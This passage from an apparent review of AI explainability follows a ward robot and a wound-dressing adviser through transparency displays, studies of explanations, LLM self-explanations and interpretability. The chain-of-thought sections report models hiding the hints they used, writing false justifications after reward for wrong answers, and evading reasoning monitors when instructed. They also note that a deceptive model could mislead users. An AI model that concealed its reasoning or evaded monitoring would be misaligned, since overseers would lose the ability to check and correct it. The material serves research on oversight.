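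Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues call finding such an explanation "model reconciliation" in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). The system compares its own model of its abilities with the person's model of them, then looks for the smallest set of corrections to her model that would make its plan the best one under her model too. Here, that set contains only the fact about the floor. If she already knew that fact and still expected the direct route, the robot would have to look for another difference between the models.

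A minimal explanation can fail when the person learns more about the system. The nurse might later learn that the robot's scanner works on the polished floor when the lights are off, and conclude that the robot should have switched them off and gone straight through. She would not have concluded this if the robot had also told her that it can't control the lights. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also look for explanations that will still hold whatever else the person learns about the system, which are usually longer.

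The robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by doing what she expects. If the route by the lifts saved only two seconds, the robot would lose less time by taking the direct corridor than by explaining the other route.

To use this method, the robot needs a model of what the nurse believes about it, called a second-order model. If that model is wrong, the robot will correct something she already knows. The method guarantees only that the plan is best according to her corrected model, and a nurse in a hurry may not work out what follows from the correction. The method also suits planning programs, which have an explicit list of facts and actions, much better than language models, which have no such list to compare with hers.

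### Displaying state, reasons and forecasts

A screen can give the nurse information before she is surprised. The best-known guide to what it should show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. The model draws on an account of what people need to act well in a changing situation. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises that account as perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Each of these corresponds to a level of the model.

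| Level | What the system shows | What the robot's screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | Taking a dressing kit to bed 4, by the lifts |
| 2 | Its reasons | The polished floor blocks the scanner |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | Arrival in 70 seconds, later if the lift is busy |

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the levels in 2016 with 30 people who directed unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. An AI agent recommended a plan for each mission and offered a second choice. People saw level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. With more levels, they performed better and trusted the agent more, but their workload and response times did not increase.

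The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information that people had, such as what their commander wanted. This makes the rise in trust more reassuring, since performance would have suffered if people had simply accepted more of its plans. It also suggests that reasons are useful when people know something the agent doesn't, because a person who sees what the agent took into account can notice what it left out. Amitai and colleagues' display of an agent's guesses brought no such gain, probably because the agent's movements already gave people most of the information.

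Most of a ward robot's work is harder to display than the recommendations in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Participants considered one recommendation at a time, whereas a nurse may glance at a screen while holding a patient's arm. Lou and colleagues argue that newer AI agents revise their plans as they go, so a forecast can be out of date before anyone reads it. Software updates, new tools and stored memories can also change how an agent behaves from one session to the next. Their paper is a commentary and does not test these claims.

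### Explaining one decision at a time

Designers can add an explanation to each piece of advice a system gives, for instance by highlighting the words or the part of a photograph that most influenced it. A useful explanation would make people more likely to accept good advice and to reject bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was good or bad.

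In one study, participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve the teams' results further. It was important that the AI was no better than the people, because with a much better AI, explanations that led people to accept every answer would have raised the team's score, and the experiment would have seemed to show that people understood the advice.

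In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some people saw its formula and others saw only its estimate. Those who saw the formula with two facts were best at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow its advice more when doing so would have helped. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them.

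Predicting a system is therefore not enough to use it well. A nurse may correctly predict that the adviser will recommend foam but not notice that foam is wrong for this patient.

Even a simple kind of model can be hard to predict. The formula for apartment prices was linear, meaning it multiplied each fact by a fixed weight and added the results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested linear models that classified text. People could edit examples and watch how the predictions and explanations changed, yet they predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help. A review has too many words for people to add up all the weights in their heads, as they can with two facts about an apartment.

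A more recent analysis suggests that explanations need to be paired with feedback on the right answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each team with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than this baseline when people received explanations but never learned the right answers, and about 0.3 standard deviations better when people also learned the right answer after each case.

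This could partly reverse the pessimistic conclusion from 2021. If the nurse finds out which wounds healed, she can learn that the adviser's explanations sound just as convincing when it gives bad advice about an infected wound. Without that feedback, an explanation only gives her another reason to agree. But the favourable figure comes from 24 results, compared with 148 without feedback, and its uncertainty range includes zero benefit. No study varied only the feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Most were also very short, with a median of 30 cases, which leaves people little time to learn about a system.

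### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can explain its own answers in words. To find out whether this helps anyone predict it, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used questions such as whether a certain patient has heart disease. A predictor saw the model's answer for one patient and had to say what the model would answer for a similar one who differed in one or two respects. It did this with and without the model's explanation. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

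normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without a model's explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30 points, or 30%. For the 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

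Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would go straight again.

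Mayne and colleagues' predictors were all language models, and people seem to benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Confidence rose more than the gain in accuracy justified, though some of the increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time. In the same study, explanations raised the accuracy of language models acting as predictors by about 15 percentage points on average for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. The language model was a poor substitute for human participants, since it agreed with their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time on the questions both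 answered.

Participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Sometimes they led to wrong predictions, because a participant abandoned a correct guess over a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

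### Whether written reasoning shows the real causes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The nurse might assume that it shows how the adviser reached its recommendation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what caused the answer.

Van Duijn and colleagues noted that models often fail to mention planted hints they used when explaining their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. After the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

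A model can leave a hint out of its explanation without inventing a reason for its answer. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The hint test's low percentages therefore overstate how often the reasoning is unconnected to the answer, but readers still won't learn about the hint from these explanations.

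A text can also be a good basis for predictions even if it leaves out part of the cause. Suppose the adviser writes in its reasoning that it recommends foam because the wound is wet, but a note in the patient's file that the consultant likes foam also influenced it. The nurse will predict the adviser's recommendation correctly for most wet wounds, but will be surprised when a patient has a different consultant.

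Developers and outside researchers also read models' reasoning for signs of intended misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this method promising but imperfect, and warns that developers' choices in building models could destroy it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

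OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities tend to improve as models become more capable, and both make their written reasoning less informative. The researchers call these imperfect measures of monitorability. Astra's design has raised concerns too. Astra uses looped Transformers, which process information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes a word. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

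Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and for some ordinary models too. This is close to rewarding simulatability, because informative reasoning helps a reader predict the output. The method doesn't guarantee that the reasoning names every cause of the output.

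### Looking inside a system

When a system's own account may be incomplete, engineers can examine its internal activity, for instance by altering that activity and checking whether the output changes, as Prakash and colleagues did. People who read the results learn what the system uses to decide, which can reveal a weakness that ordinary tests missed, such as the image classifier's reliance on spoons.

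It is harder to show that this knowledge improves anyone's predictions. Some of the explanations that Poché and colleagues tested describe a system's internal activity as a set of concepts. For a system that identified people's professions from their biographies, one method gave words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence that someone was a dentist. Another gave words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Language models predicted the system equally well with either method, at 71% averaged over the prompts that included concepts. The first method's words seem much more informative, but language models that already know what a dentist is had little need of them. Concepts seemed to help more on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where the language models couldn't work out the answer on their own.

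These methods require access to the system's internals, so few people can use them directly. Those who can usually work for the developer, audit the system with the developer's permission, or study a model that anyone can download. The nurse can still benefit if an engineer turns a finding into advice she can follow. For example, "don't rely on it for photographs taken under yellow light" is more useful to her than a diagram of the components that respond to colour. She then depends on someone to repeat the examination after each update.

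### A system that teaches people about itself

An engineer tells every nurse the same thing, although one may already know about the yellow light and another may not know that the adviser uses colour at all. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should find out what each person understands about it and teach them the rest. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers examine a system's internals without its participation.

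The proposal has three components. The first is proactive assistance, in which the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question. The second is a conversation of several turns, so that both sides can correct misunderstandings. The third is a mutual mental model, a form of mutual theory of mind in which the AI system itself is the subject of the conversation. The system tracks what the person knows and has misunderstood, and uses this to help her understand the system better.

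For example, the nurse might ask the dressing adviser why it recommended foam. The adviser infers from her question that she knows wound care but not how it reads photographs, so it skips wound care and explains that it judges moisture partly from shine and colour. It then shows her a photograph taken under a yellow lamp and asks her to predict its recommendation. If she gets this wrong, it uses her answer to decide what to explain next.

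Kim and colleagues argue that without a model of the user, a system would have to guess what she needs or explain everything at length. They also value the user's understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will fall behind as AI systems improve. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that would work out what a player almost understands, set puzzles at that level and answer questions.

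Kim and colleagues describe these examples as hypothetical and report no experiment. To test the idea, some nurses could talk with an adviser that adapts to them while others read a fixed explanation, and both groups could then predict what the adviser would recommend for new wounds. But the results would be hard to reproduce, because each person's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are alike. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for some of this work. The results could be badly misleading, given how differently people and language models responded to explanations in Hong and Roth's study.

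A model may also be unable to explain how it reaches its answers. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who produces perfect sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. The adviser could adapt its lesson to the nurse but mistakenly tell her that it uses colour, when it relies on something else in the photographs. Good teaching would then make her more confident in a false explanation of how the adviser works.

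The method's greatest limit is that it needs a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could use its information about the nurse to mislead her. Even with an honest model, a conversation may miss important behaviour, so Kim and colleagues think inspective methods may be better where safety is critical. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internal activity. For example, if the adviser says that the colour of the light makes no difference, engineers can change the activity that represents colour and see whether the recommendation changes.
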